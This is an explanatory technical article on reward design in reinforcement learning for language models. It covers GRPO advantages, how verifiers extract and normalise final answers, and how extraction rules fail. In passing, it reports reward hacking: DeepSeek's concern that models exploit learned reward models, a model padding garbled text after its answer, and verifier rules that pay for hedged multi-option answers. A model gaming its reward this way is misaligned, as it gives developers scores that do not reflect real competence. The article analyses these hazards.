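# Rewarding decisions rather than wording: answer extraction and normalisation in reinforcement learning for language models

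## How language models are trained and tested on final answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes a response, the program compares the answer in it with an answer key, and the result sets a reward that makes similar responses more or less likely. Most openly published reasoning models are trained with some version of this process.

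A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Researchers call this sampling, and its randomness means the same prompt can produce a different text each time. Everything the model writes for one prompt is its response. A reasoning model's response usually starts with a chain of thought, where it works through the problem, and ends with a final answer, such as a number, the letter of an option or a call to an outside tool. The model's choice is what the final answer means, regardless of notation, so "39", "39.0" and "thirty-nine" all express the same choice.

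Developers train a language model in stages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) compares these stages using a single mathematical form. Pretraining fits the model to trillions of tokens of existing text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller collection of good responses to instructions. Both stages teach the model to imitate text, and every token of that text has equal weight in training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text itself, and a score called the reward determines whether training makes that text more or less likely, and by how much.

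In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a second neural network trained on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. RLVR uses a verifier instead. For programming tasks, the verifier may run the code against tests. For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, it looks for the final answer and compares it with the reference answer, the one given in the answer key.

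### One question through the loop

An easy question might be, "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 57 rolls. How many are left?" The answer in the key is 39.

The training program first puts the question into a template that tells the model where the final answer should go. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), used a template that asked for the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. The model then samples several responses to the same prompt. Suppose there are four:

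| Response | Working | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 8 = 96, then 96 − 57 | 39 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 10 trays hold 80; 80 − 57 = 23; the other 2 trays add 16 | 39 rolls | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 12 × 8 = 96, then a slip in 96 − 57 | 49 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 12 × 8 = 96, with the sale forgotten | 96 | 0 | −1 |

The verifier supplies the rewards. The last column comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the usual training method for this kind of work, which compares each response with the others to the same prompt. If the group has G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

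$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The formula subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around that average. Here the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1. If only response 1 had been right, the average would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so response 1 would get +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. With k right answers out of G, a right response gets √((G−k)/k) and a wrong one gets −√(k/(G−k)), so a rare success gets a large positive value and an equally rare failure gets a negative value of the same size.

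Finally, the optimiser updates the model's parameters to make the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more probable in their context, and the tokens of responses with a negative advantage less probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives every token of a response the same advantage when the reward depends only on the outcome, and this is still the normal practice. If response 1 had contained a false start before reaching 39, the update would have reinforced the false start too. GRPO also limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the training objective in one update, and many versions add a penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the model.

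The loop then starts again with other questions. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, using 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question. Over 10,400 steps, this produced about 5.3 million responses, too many to mark by hand. Responses were limited to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. During the run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

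### Groups with equal rewards

Suppose that all four responses end in 39. Every reward equals the average, so the numerator is zero, and the rewards have no spread, so the denominator is also zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) treats the formula as undefined here and follows the standard implementations in setting every advantage to 0. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which also gives 0. Either way, the rewards do not change the model. Four wrong answers have the same effect as four right ones, because GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within the group.

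There is an exact version of this for right-or-wrong rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the update from one question, setting aside clipping and the drift penalty, is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here s̄₊ is the average direction in which to move the parameters to make the right responses more likely, and s̄₋ is the same average for the wrong ones. The difference between them sets the direction of the update. The multiplier σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.5 when half the responses in the group are right and 0 when all are right or all are wrong.

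Unanimous groups are common. If the model gets a question right with probability p, and its G responses are independent, they all receive the same mark with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. For eight responses that is under 1% on a question the model solves half the time, but 66% on one it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, and got 44% for groups of eight. He and colleagues saw between 28% and 45% in actual training runs with models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. (They describe this as a share of training batches, though their metric counts groups within a batch.)

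They also report that the share of such groups early in training predicts final accuracy fairly well, with an R² of 0.617 across 245 runs. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the empty groups themselves reduce accuracy, because the runs differed in model size and question difficulty. A small model trained on hard questions will have many all-wrong groups and a poor final score whether or not those groups impair training.

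*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, tests this more directly. It discards groups of answers that all received the same reward and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with mixed rewards. When the researchers added this filter as the last of several changes, the model's AIME score rose from 42 to 50.

### What the verifier does

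So far the verifier has simply returned a 1 or a 0. To get there from a page of working it has three jobs, which Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, treats as separate design decisions:

1. Extraction locates the final answer inside the response, for instance by taking whatever stands between the answer tags.
2. Normalisation rewrites that answer in a standard form, so that "39 rolls" becomes "39".
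3. The equivalence check compares the result with the reference answer and decides whether the two express the same choice.

Some projects keep answer checking simple. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), the model must put its answer between tags, and the verifier accepts only an exact match with the reference. *DAPO* uses a language model to rewrite questions so that every answer is a whole number, which leaves little to normalise.

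Any of the three steps can go wrong, so a verifier may reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Xin tested four widely used verifier set-ups for mathematics and found both kinds of error. In some cases, a verifier accepted an expression but rejected it with a full stop added. One verifier accepted 10,001 when the reference answer was 10,000, because it accepted any number within 0.01% of the reference.

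*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, defines the false positive rate as the probability that a wrong response earns the reward, and the false negative rate as the probability that a right response does not. The first is a fraction of wrong responses and the second a fraction of right ones, so the lower rate can still produce more errors. If 100 of 1,000 responses are right, a false negative rate of 10% denies the reward to 10 right responses, while a false positive rate of 2% rewards 18 wrong ones.

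In training, a verifier's mistake changes the advantages. In the earlier example, where all four responses end in 39, if the verifier rejects one response because of a full stop, that response gets an advantage of −1.73 and the other three get +0.58. A correct verifier would have produced no update.

The same kind of program also marks benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which developers report a model's accuracy. Two common ones are GSM8K, made of grade-school word problems, and MATH, made of competition problems. Marking a benchmark uses the first half of the training loop, in which the model responds and the verifier marks each response, but doesn't update the model. The accuracy is the share of responses marked right. Sometimes the same code is used for both training and testing. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, computed training rewards with the marking logic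 they used to evaluate models on MATH. A fault in shared code like this can affect both what the model learns and the score meant to show how much it learned.

### From reward models to answer checking

Lambert and colleagues named RLVR in November 2024 in their paper on Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. RLVR was the final stage of the models' training. The paper describes it as the existing RLHF objective with the reward model replaced by a verification function, and credits earlier work with using answer matching to improve mathematical skill. The team made the method part of a general-purpose training recipe, applying it both to mathematics and to instructions whose fulfilment a program can check.

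The details differ from what later became standard. A correct answer earned 10 points and any other answer earned none. The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that trains an additional network to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group average. The model with 8 billion parameters improved modestly, from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. The model with 70 billion parameters stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K, where it had little room to improve. Adding a reward model's score to the verifier's verdict gave worse results on GSM8K than the verdict alone.

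GRPO appeared nine months before the name RLVR, and it first used a learned reward model. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses to each question and scored them with this reward model. The reward model's own training data was labelled by a rule that judged whether the answer was correct. The reward signal therefore already came from the answer key, but indirectly, through a neural network.

*DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, scored mathematics answers without a neural network. A response earned 1 if its answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not, and a separate reward covered the use of the tags. The mathematics set held 26,000 questions whose answers were numbers, expressions or equations, and another 22,000 science questions were multiple choice. DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Gupta and Joshi credit this work with popularising the approach,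 and Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the RLVR stage of Tülu 3 as a precursor to it.

DeepSeek said it did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the training process, and because they can lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds responses that score well without being good. The company still needed reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, where no answer key exists. It used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

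## Why the reward should depend on the choice and not on the wording

DeepSeek's rule for mathematics gave a reward of 1 for a matching answer and ignored the text that led to it. This is better than rewarding the whole response for resembling a worked solution, even though that would use more of the information in the solution. A little notation shows why.

### From responses to choices

Let x be the prompt and y a complete response, including the chain of thought. The model generates y with probability π(y | x), the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Let D(y) be the choice that y expresses. Responses 1 and 2 in the baker example have different working, but D(y) is 39 for both. If a response has no final answer, for example because it reached the length limit, D(y) is the special value ⊥.

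Many responses express the same choice, so the probability of a choice c is a sum over all of them:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{y\,:\,D(y) = c} \pi(y \mid x)$$

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes an alternative to GRPO, starts from this sum. It treats the chain of thought as a hidden variable and gets the answer from it with a fixed decoding function, such as a program that extracts a boxed answer. *RL2ML* (2026) uses the same set-up.

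The sum requires a rule for when two answers are the same. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, used such a rule to test whether part of a document yields the same answer as the whole. They count two answers as the same if the strings are identical or the meanings are equivalent, as with "2012" and "year 2012". The rule should be an equivalence relation, which sorts all possible answers into non-overlapping groups. D(y) is then the group containing the response's answer.

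Some comparison rules fail this requirement, such as the one in Xin's example, where a verifier accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference. Under that rule, 10,000 matches 10,001, and 10,001 matches 10,002, but 10,000 does not match 10,002. The rule therefore does not divide numbers into separate choices, although the verifier can still return a reward because it only compares an answer with the reference.

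### What the expected reward depends on

Suppose the reward r depends on the choice alone. The expected reward J is the average reward over all responses, weighted by their probabilities. Grouping the responses by choice gives

$$J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(D(y)) = \sum_c r(c)\, P(c \mid x)$$

and the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises J fastest, is

$$\nabla J = \sum_c r(c)\, \nabla P(c \mid x)$$

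Both depend on the model only through the choice probabilities. If the reward is 1 for the right choice c\* and 0 for everything else, J is P(c\* | x), the model's pass rate on the question. A parameter change that moves probability from one wording of "39" to another, without changing the total probability of 39, does not change the expected reward. If the reward depended on the wording, some of these changes would raise the expected reward, and part of each update would go into matching a style.

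Since ⊥ earns 0, the model also gains by putting its answer where the verifier can extract it. The reward therefore depends on form, but only on the form of the final answer.

GRPO does not follow ∇J exactly, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* shows that this changes only the weight of each question. If p is a question's pass rate, the expected update has the form w(p)∇p for plain reinforcement learning, GRPO and the paper's own method, with a different w for each. For GRPO with large groups, w is 1/√(p(1−p)), so questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right count for more. The result leaves out some practical details that depend on the text. The penalty for drifting from a reference model compares token probabilities, and the original GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length.

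### Rewards that depend on the text

The strictest reward on the text would reward a response only if it matched a reference solution word for word. Suppose the solution has 200 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.9 given the tokens before it. The whole text then has a probability of 0.9²⁰⁰, about 1 in 1.4 billion. In a run of 5.3 million responses, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, the chance of even one match would be about 0.4%. Any group of responses without a match would have equal rewards and produce no update.

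Word-overlap scores avoid this by paying for partial resemblance. ROUGE-L, a common one, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the texts are equally long, the score is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in one text. Take this 15-word reference solution to the baker question: "12 trays of 8 make 96 rolls. After selling 57, the baker has 39 left." Two responses of the same length might score as follows:

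| Response | Choice | Words shared in order | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12 trays of 8 make 96 rolls. After selling 57, the baker has 49 left." | 49 (wrong) | 14 | 0.93 |
| "Ten trays hold 80 rolls. Selling 57 leaves 23. Two trays add 16, making 39." | 39 (right) | 5 | 0.33 |

If these two responses formed a GRPO group with ROUGE-L as the reward, the wrong one would get an advantage of +1 and the right one −1. The update would teach the model to copy the reference's phrasing and get the subtraction wrong. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference solution has a milder version of the same problem, because the answer is one word of fifteen and gets the same weight as "trays".

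Overlap scores give almost every response some reward, so groups rarely tie and nearly every question yields an update. This helps only if a higher score tends to mean a better choice, and the evidence on how reasoning differs between choices is discouraging.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave language models documents that contradicted facts about people and works, and asked the same question under different instructions. In 71 cases, a model gave opposite answers under two sets of instructions. The study used a neural network to represent the meaning of each chain of thought as a list of numbers, then compared the lists by cosine similarity. Chains that led to opposite answers had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 for chains that led to the same answer and 0.140 for chains about unrelated questions. For instance, Claude Sonnet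 4.6 recited the same three facts about the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki in two chains, but allowed that he might be a politician in one and rejected the idea in the other.

A reward based on this similarity would mostly measure whether the response was on topic. The study probably overstates the resemblance, because it first removed phrases such as "the document says", which are among the words most likely to differ when the answer does. The gap also varied between models and was statistically reliable only for GPT-4o.

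Judging whether the chain of thought is correct, whatever its wording, would not recover the choice either. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) put reasoning models under adversarial pressure to change their answers. When the answer of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, first flipped, the reasoning was still correct in about half the cases on two of the question sets. On GSM8K the figure was 32%, which the paper attributes to the answer usually being the last step of the arithmetic. D(y) therefore has to come from the final answer. (The opposite case, a right answer after bad reasoning, is a weakness of outcome rewards in general.)

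### Updates still act on words

The gradient of the right choice's probability contains a sum over every response that expresses it. No program can go through them all, so training estimates the gradient from samples, using the identity

$$\nabla P(c^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{D(y) = c^*\}\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The indicator in bold is 1 if the response expresses the right choice and 0 otherwise. The other factor is the direction that makes the sampled text more likely. So the update reinforces the particular words the model wrote, even though the reward depends only on the choice.

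As a result, equal rewards do not have equal effects. Consider a model that can give only three responses: two wordings of the right answer, A and B, and one wrong response. Each has a logit, a raw score, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to logit i is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - J)$$

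Wordings A and B have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, so J is 0.4:

| Response | Probability | Reward | Reward − J | Gradient | Probability after one step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, wording A | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.383 |
| Right, wording B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.113 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.24 | 0.504 |

Both correct wordings become more likely, and the pass rate rises from 40% to nearly 50%. But the update raises A's logit three times as much as B's because the model writes A three times as often, so the ratio of A to B grows from 3 to about 3.4. The same happens with GRPO. In a typical group of ten, A appears three times and B once, and each of these answers has an advantage of +1.22, so A's logit gets three increases of the same size as B's one.

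*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves a general version of this. Any model that puts all its probability on correct responses is optimal for the RLVR objective, whether it always gives the same one or spreads its probability evenly. The training process therefore determines which of these models results. If one correct response is more probable than another, the expected update widens the gap in proportion to the difference between their probabilities. A correct response with a probability far below one over the group size rarely appears in a group. With groups of 16, a response with a probability of 0.1% appears in about 1.6% of groups, and the rest of the time it loses probability to the responses that do appear. In a small simulation with three correct outputs, GRPO concentrated on the one that started with the highest probability. When all three started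 equal, it concentrated on an arbitrary one.

If a question has one right choice and the model answers once, a shift from wording B to wording A does no harm. But many users of RLVR sample several responses and keep the best, so variety is useful to them. Lochab and colleagues penalise uneven probabilities among right responses. On AIME 2024, this raised the chance of at least one right answer in 64 tries by up to 10 percentage points.

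When a question has several right choices, the same process can remove choices as well as wordings. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this, ModeBench, in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. Its verifier returns either a failure or the identity of the solution, such as the particular colouring of a graph, so differences in phrasing do not count as variety. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters using three reinforcement learning methods on five kinds of task. In 14 of the 15 combinations of method and task, two right responses were less likely to contain different solutions after training.

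OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got all 1,024 responses right on the benchmark's third level of graph-colouring problems, yet 95.1% of pairs of responses to the same problem gave the same colouring. The researchers had no earlier version of the model to compare, so they cannot show that RLVR narrowed its range of solutions. To counter narrowing during training, they store one example of each solution found and train on the stored examples equally often, so the model can keep learning from a rare solution without sampling it again.

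### How much texts and choices vary between runs

So far we have assumed that wording varies a lot while the choice stays the same. We can test how often this happens by running one model on the same question repeatedly.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to 0, where a model should always pick the most probable token and so write the same text every time. They then computed the share of questions on which all ten raw texts were identical and the share on which all ten parsed answers were. "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" are different raw texts with the same parsed answer.

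These are the results for GPT-4o, with a few example questions and answers in the prompt:

| Task | Same answer in all ten runs | Same text in all ten runs | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 99.6% | 36.8% | 100% |
| Navigation | 99.6% | 46.0% | 98.8% |
| Ruin names | 95.2% | 0% | 90.8% |
| Public relations | 92.7% | 37.3% | 76.4% |
| European history | 81.2% | 9.1% | 81.5% |
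| Professional accounting | 66.7% | 4.6% | 74.5% |
| Geometric shapes | 63.2% | 0% | 68.4% |
| College mathematics | 50.0% | 0% | 69.0% |

In the "Ruin names" task, a model picks the funniest edit of a band's or film's name. GPT-4o answered each of the 250 questions ten times. Its ten responses to a question were never all worded identically, but on 95.2% of the questions they all chose the same option.

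Identical texts must parse to identical answers, so agreement on answers can never be lower than agreement on texts. (One of the 80 combinations of model, task and prompt breaks this rule, with 97.2% for texts and 95.6% for answers, so either the parser or the table has a fault.) The size of the gap, which varies with the task, is therefore more informative than its direction. In college mathematics, half the questions got at least two different answers in ten runs. Agreement on answers was generally higher where a model was more accurate and where its outputs were shorter.

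All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Atil and colleagues did not prompt them to reason step by step, and warn that much of the answer parser is hard-coded. Measurements on newer models, including some that write long chains of thought, show a similar gap.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical texts. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then generates every later token from a different text.

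The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, with its reasoning mode off. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Those would be the same choice if the question had been which city he was born in, but only "Queens, New York" would answer which borough. When the company made the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

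Such differences have more room to grow in long chains of thought. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the texts diverged on over 90% of the problems in MATH500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, but the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups was only about 1 percentage point. On AIME 2024 it was 9 points. That test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, but a spread of 9 points still means several answers changed between right and wrong. Both figures could also miss changes that cancel out, with one answer going from right to wrong and another from wrong to right.

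Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, avoid this problem by comparing results question by question. They ran Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode twice at temperature 0 on 6,596 versions of GSM8K questions. The output texts differed, but only 1.7% of the results changed between right and wrong. This probably understates how often the choice changed, since two different wrong answers count as the same result. Across the models and question sets they tested, rewording the question changed up to 16.4% of results, while repeating it unchanged changed at most 4.9%.

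A model can also keep making the same choice when sampling is random, as it is in training. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) drew three responses to each of 60 questions at a temperature of 0.6. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer all three times on 93% of questions from ProsQA, a logic test. The paper links this consistency to answers that settle before the reasoning ends. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer all three times on 75% of questions from MATH.

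### Labels, tool calls and end states

Besides a number or an option letter, D(y) can be the label in a classification task. For a program, what the code does when it runs matters more than its text. Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026), in *PromptResponse*, had GPT-4o solve 164 programming problems ten times in each of five prompt formats. They recorded how many of the ten programs passed all the tests, and separately measured how similar the texts were using ROUGE-L. ModeBench identifies a Python solution by the values it returns, so two programs with different variable names but the same outputs count as one choice.

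A tool call is a structured request to outside software, such as a search engine or a calendar. The model's choice is the tool's name and the values of its arguments. Spacing and the order of named arguments don't affect that choice, and a verifier can ignore them by parsing the call before comparing it. Faghih and colleagues used structured checks of this kind.

*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) compared 180 pairs of tool-using runs at temperature 0 and found identical raw output in 100 of them. In the other 80 pairs, some runs took a different route to the same tools, which is a difference in wording if only the tools matter. Other runs left out the wrapper that marks text as a tool call. A program that relies on the wrapper finds no call in that output, so D(y) is ⊥.

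An AI agent makes many tool calls in a row and reads the result of each before making the next. The response y is then the whole sequence, and D(y) can be the state the agent leaves behind, such as the contents of a database or a folder. The earlier argument still holds because the tool results affect the probability of the sequence but do not depend directly on the model's parameters, so the gradient acts only on the tokens the model wrote.

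Suppose two agents are each asked to move a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday. One edits the calendar entry, and the other deletes it and creates a new one. If D(y) is the final calendar, both agents made the same choice. But deleting the entry may have sent every guest a cancellation notice. If that matters, D(y) must also include the messages sent, though it can still leave out details such as log times and temporary files.

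## Finding the final answer in a long response

A program can parse a tool call by its structure, but in an ordinary response the final answer may be a single letter after thousands of words that also mention every other option. Strict extraction methods accept an answer only in a set place, so they miss correct answers written elsewhere. Loose methods nearly always return something, but it may not be the final answer.

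### Required formats

The strictest method is to tell the model where to put its answer and look nowhere else. Common markers are a box, written `\boxed{39}` in the typesetting language LaTeX, a line that starts with "Answer:", and a pair of tags. The extraction code takes the whole response and returns the contents of the marker, or nothing if the marker is missing. In *SuperRL*, a training method that mixes reinforcement learning with worked solutions, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) ask for a box and, for models that use tags, read the box inside the answer tags.

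A box can contain other braces, as in `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, and a pattern that stops at the first closing brace returns `\frac{1`. The code in NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to writing verifiers, finds the last box, then adds one for each opening brace and subtracts one for each closing brace until the count reaches zero. If a response stops inside its last box, the count never reaches zero and the function returns nothing, even when an earlier box is complete.

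The guide's example for "Answer:" lines searches for that word in upper or lower case, then a colon, then a single letter, and checks that the letter is one of the options. It finds nothing in `**Answer:** B`, because the asterisks that make the label bold come between the colon and the letter. Given "Answer: a prime number", it returns option A. The example also takes the first match, although the guide itself advises taking the last so that intermediate reasoning doesn't win. (NVIDIA condensed the example from a longer verifier that does handle bold text.)

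Models also put their answer where they should but in a form the extraction rule doesn't accept. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran five extraction rules on the outputs of five reasoning models. On multiple-choice questions, the models often gave the text of an option, such as "Merton", when the rule required its letter.

Answer tags alone don't stop a model from writing more text after the answer. *Ring-Zero* (2026) compared two formats in reinforcement learning. Under the looser format, the model learned to keep adding garbled text after its answer, so responses grew quickly while the reward stayed flat. The stricter format prevented this growth by requiring the response to end immediately after a closing answer tag.

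### The end of the response

A less strict program searches only the last few hundred characters for a number or an option letter. Conclusions usually come at the end, so this excludes most of the rejected candidate answers that appear earlier.

Searching only the end of a response can miss the answer if a long closing remark follows it. If a response gives 39 as the answer and then spends 400 characters checking the subtraction, a 300-character window contains the check but not the answer. A long boxed expression can also start before the window, which then contains only the end of the box. A wider window avoids both problems but includes more candidates that the model abandoned.

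### Chains of fallback patterns

Many verifiers try a strict pattern first and move to looser ones if it finds nothing. A simple chain for questions with options A to D might be:

```
function extract(response):
    patterns = [
        "\boxed{X}",
        "answer is X"  or  "Answer: X",
        "(X)" within the last 200 characters,
        X standing alone as a capital letter
    ]
    for pattern in patterns:
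        matches = every X from A to D that fits pattern
        if there are matches:
            return the last one
    return NO_ANSWER
```

Suppose the question is how a price changes if a shop raises it by 20% and then cuts it by 20%. Option B is "4% lower" and option C is "4% higher". A long response ends like this:

> 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the answer is B. Wait, the cut applies to a larger amount, so maybe the answer is C. Let me try 100. It goes up to 120, then down by 24 to 96. So it's (B) after all, not (C). A price that rises and falls by the same percentage always ends lower.

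A person would read this as B. The patterns find the following:

| Pattern | Matches in order | Last match | First match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | none | none | none |
| "answer is X" | B, C | C | B |
| "(X)" near the end | B, C | C | B |
| Letter standing alone | B, C, B, C, A | A | B |

The chain stops at the second pattern and returns C. The looser patterns would also have failed, since one finds the rejected option and the other finds the first word of the last sentence. Taking the first match gives B, but only because the model's first guess was right. If the response had ended with `\boxed{B}`, the chain would have returned B at the first step.

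MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, extracts answers using a series of fallbacks. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) lists the steps: "answer is X", then "Answer: X", then the last standalone letter from A to J, and finally a random option. With ten options, the third step can mistake the pronoun "I" for the ninth option.

The random guess is right one time in ten. If a fifth of a model's responses reached that step, guessing would add about two percentage points to its accuracy. The same rule would be worse in training, because it could reinforce a response with no readable answer. In a group of eight with no other right answers, one lucky guess would get an advantage of +2.65.

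How often a chain of extraction rules has to use its looser rules depends on the model. Nowak and colleagues built their own chain for MMLU-Pro, which extracts the text of an option instead of its letter and tries the last sentence of the response before guessing. The first pattern was enough for over 95% of the responses from ten of the 13 models. For an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it was enough for 73%, and 17% went to the last-sentence rule, mainly because of formatting faults such as missing spaces. Comparing that model with the others therefore partly compares extraction rules. Random guesses were almost never necessary.

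Extracting answers to yes-or-no questions requires matching phrases, and negation can reverse a phrase's meaning. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, asked Llama 3 8B whether it agreed with users' opinions. The parser looked for "yes" or "no" at the start of the reply, then near the start of each of the first three sentences, and then for phrases such as "I agree" or "absolutely". The phrase check initially counted "absolutely not" as agreement. Buchan estimates that this error affected about 0.2% of replies, and fixed it by also checking the next word.

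Replies that opened with one view and then argued for the opposite were a harder problem, and made up about 2% of those that the later steps parsed. A better pattern can't settle these, because the reply contains both answers. The parser found no answer in 73 of 2,000 replies, and Buchan left them out of the analysis. This is reasonable if they resemble the other replies, but it overstates how often a model agrees if the model is vague mainly when it disagrees.

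The wording of the question can also cause a chain to extract the wrong answer. Jo and colleagues point out that when a question asks which statement is *not* correct, a pattern that matches "X is correct" may return an option the model has just ruled out.

### The last number or letter

The loosest rule takes the last number or option letter anywhere in the response. Liu and colleagues use it in training as a fallback when the verifier finds no boxed answer. It extracts the wrong answer when the model adds a detail containing another number or letter after the correct one, so "39 rolls are left out of the original 96" is read as 96. The fallback also weakens the incentive to box the answer, because a response without a box can still earn the full reward.

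In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) compared ways of combining answers from several language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with four options. The "last capital letter" rule worked on short answers but picked up stray letters from long justifications, which put three of their baselines below the 25% expected from random guessing. They replaced it with a series of rules that looks for a letter in bold, then "answer is X", then a letter at the start, and finally the first option letter standing alone. They recommend treating any score below chance as a warning of a parsing fault. This check would miss a milder fault, such as one that lowers accuracy from 80% to 60%.

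Some answers contained no option letter. One gave "the authority to coin money" for the option "Coining money". For one baseline, the new patterns left 227 answers unmatched, and a language model matched 65 of them to an option. The other 162 did not contain a choice.

Numbers bring in local conventions. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined MGSM, which consists of 250 GSM8K problems translated into ten languages. A widely used parser for it deletes commas, treats a full stop as a decimal point, takes the last number after the word for "answer" and drops any zeros at the end of a decimal. This works for English but not for French:

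| Written in a French answer | Meaning | Parser returns |
|---|---|---|
| 2.000 | two thousand | 2 |
| 2 000 | two thousand | 000 |
| 2,50 | two and a half | 250 |

GPT-5 scored 80.0% in French and 97.6% in English. Allowing for French number formats raised the French score by 10 percentage points, and correcting faulty questions added another 8.4. In Bengali, the main problem was that Google's Gemma models often answered in Bengali numerals.

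Peter and colleagues' replacement takes the last number in the response and drops two zeros after a comma or full stop, assuming these are the cents in a price. They note that this works because every answer in the set is a whole number, and that other tasks would need a different rule.

### Conflicting and revised answers

A response may contain several boxes because the model boxed its intermediate results. In the baker problem, it might box 96 and then 39, and taking the last box gives the right answer. But if the model puts the two solutions of an equation in separate boxes, taking the last box returns only one of them. Instructing the model in the prompt to put all solutions in one box can prevent this.

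A hedge such as "B or C" is different because the model has not chosen. Suppose that B has a 50% chance of being right and C a 30% chance. The verifier's policy determines which way of answering pays best:

| Policy | Chance of reward for "B or C" | Chance of reward for "B" | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the last answer | 30% | 50% | Naming the likelier option last |
| Accept any match | 80% | 50% | Listing as many options as possible |
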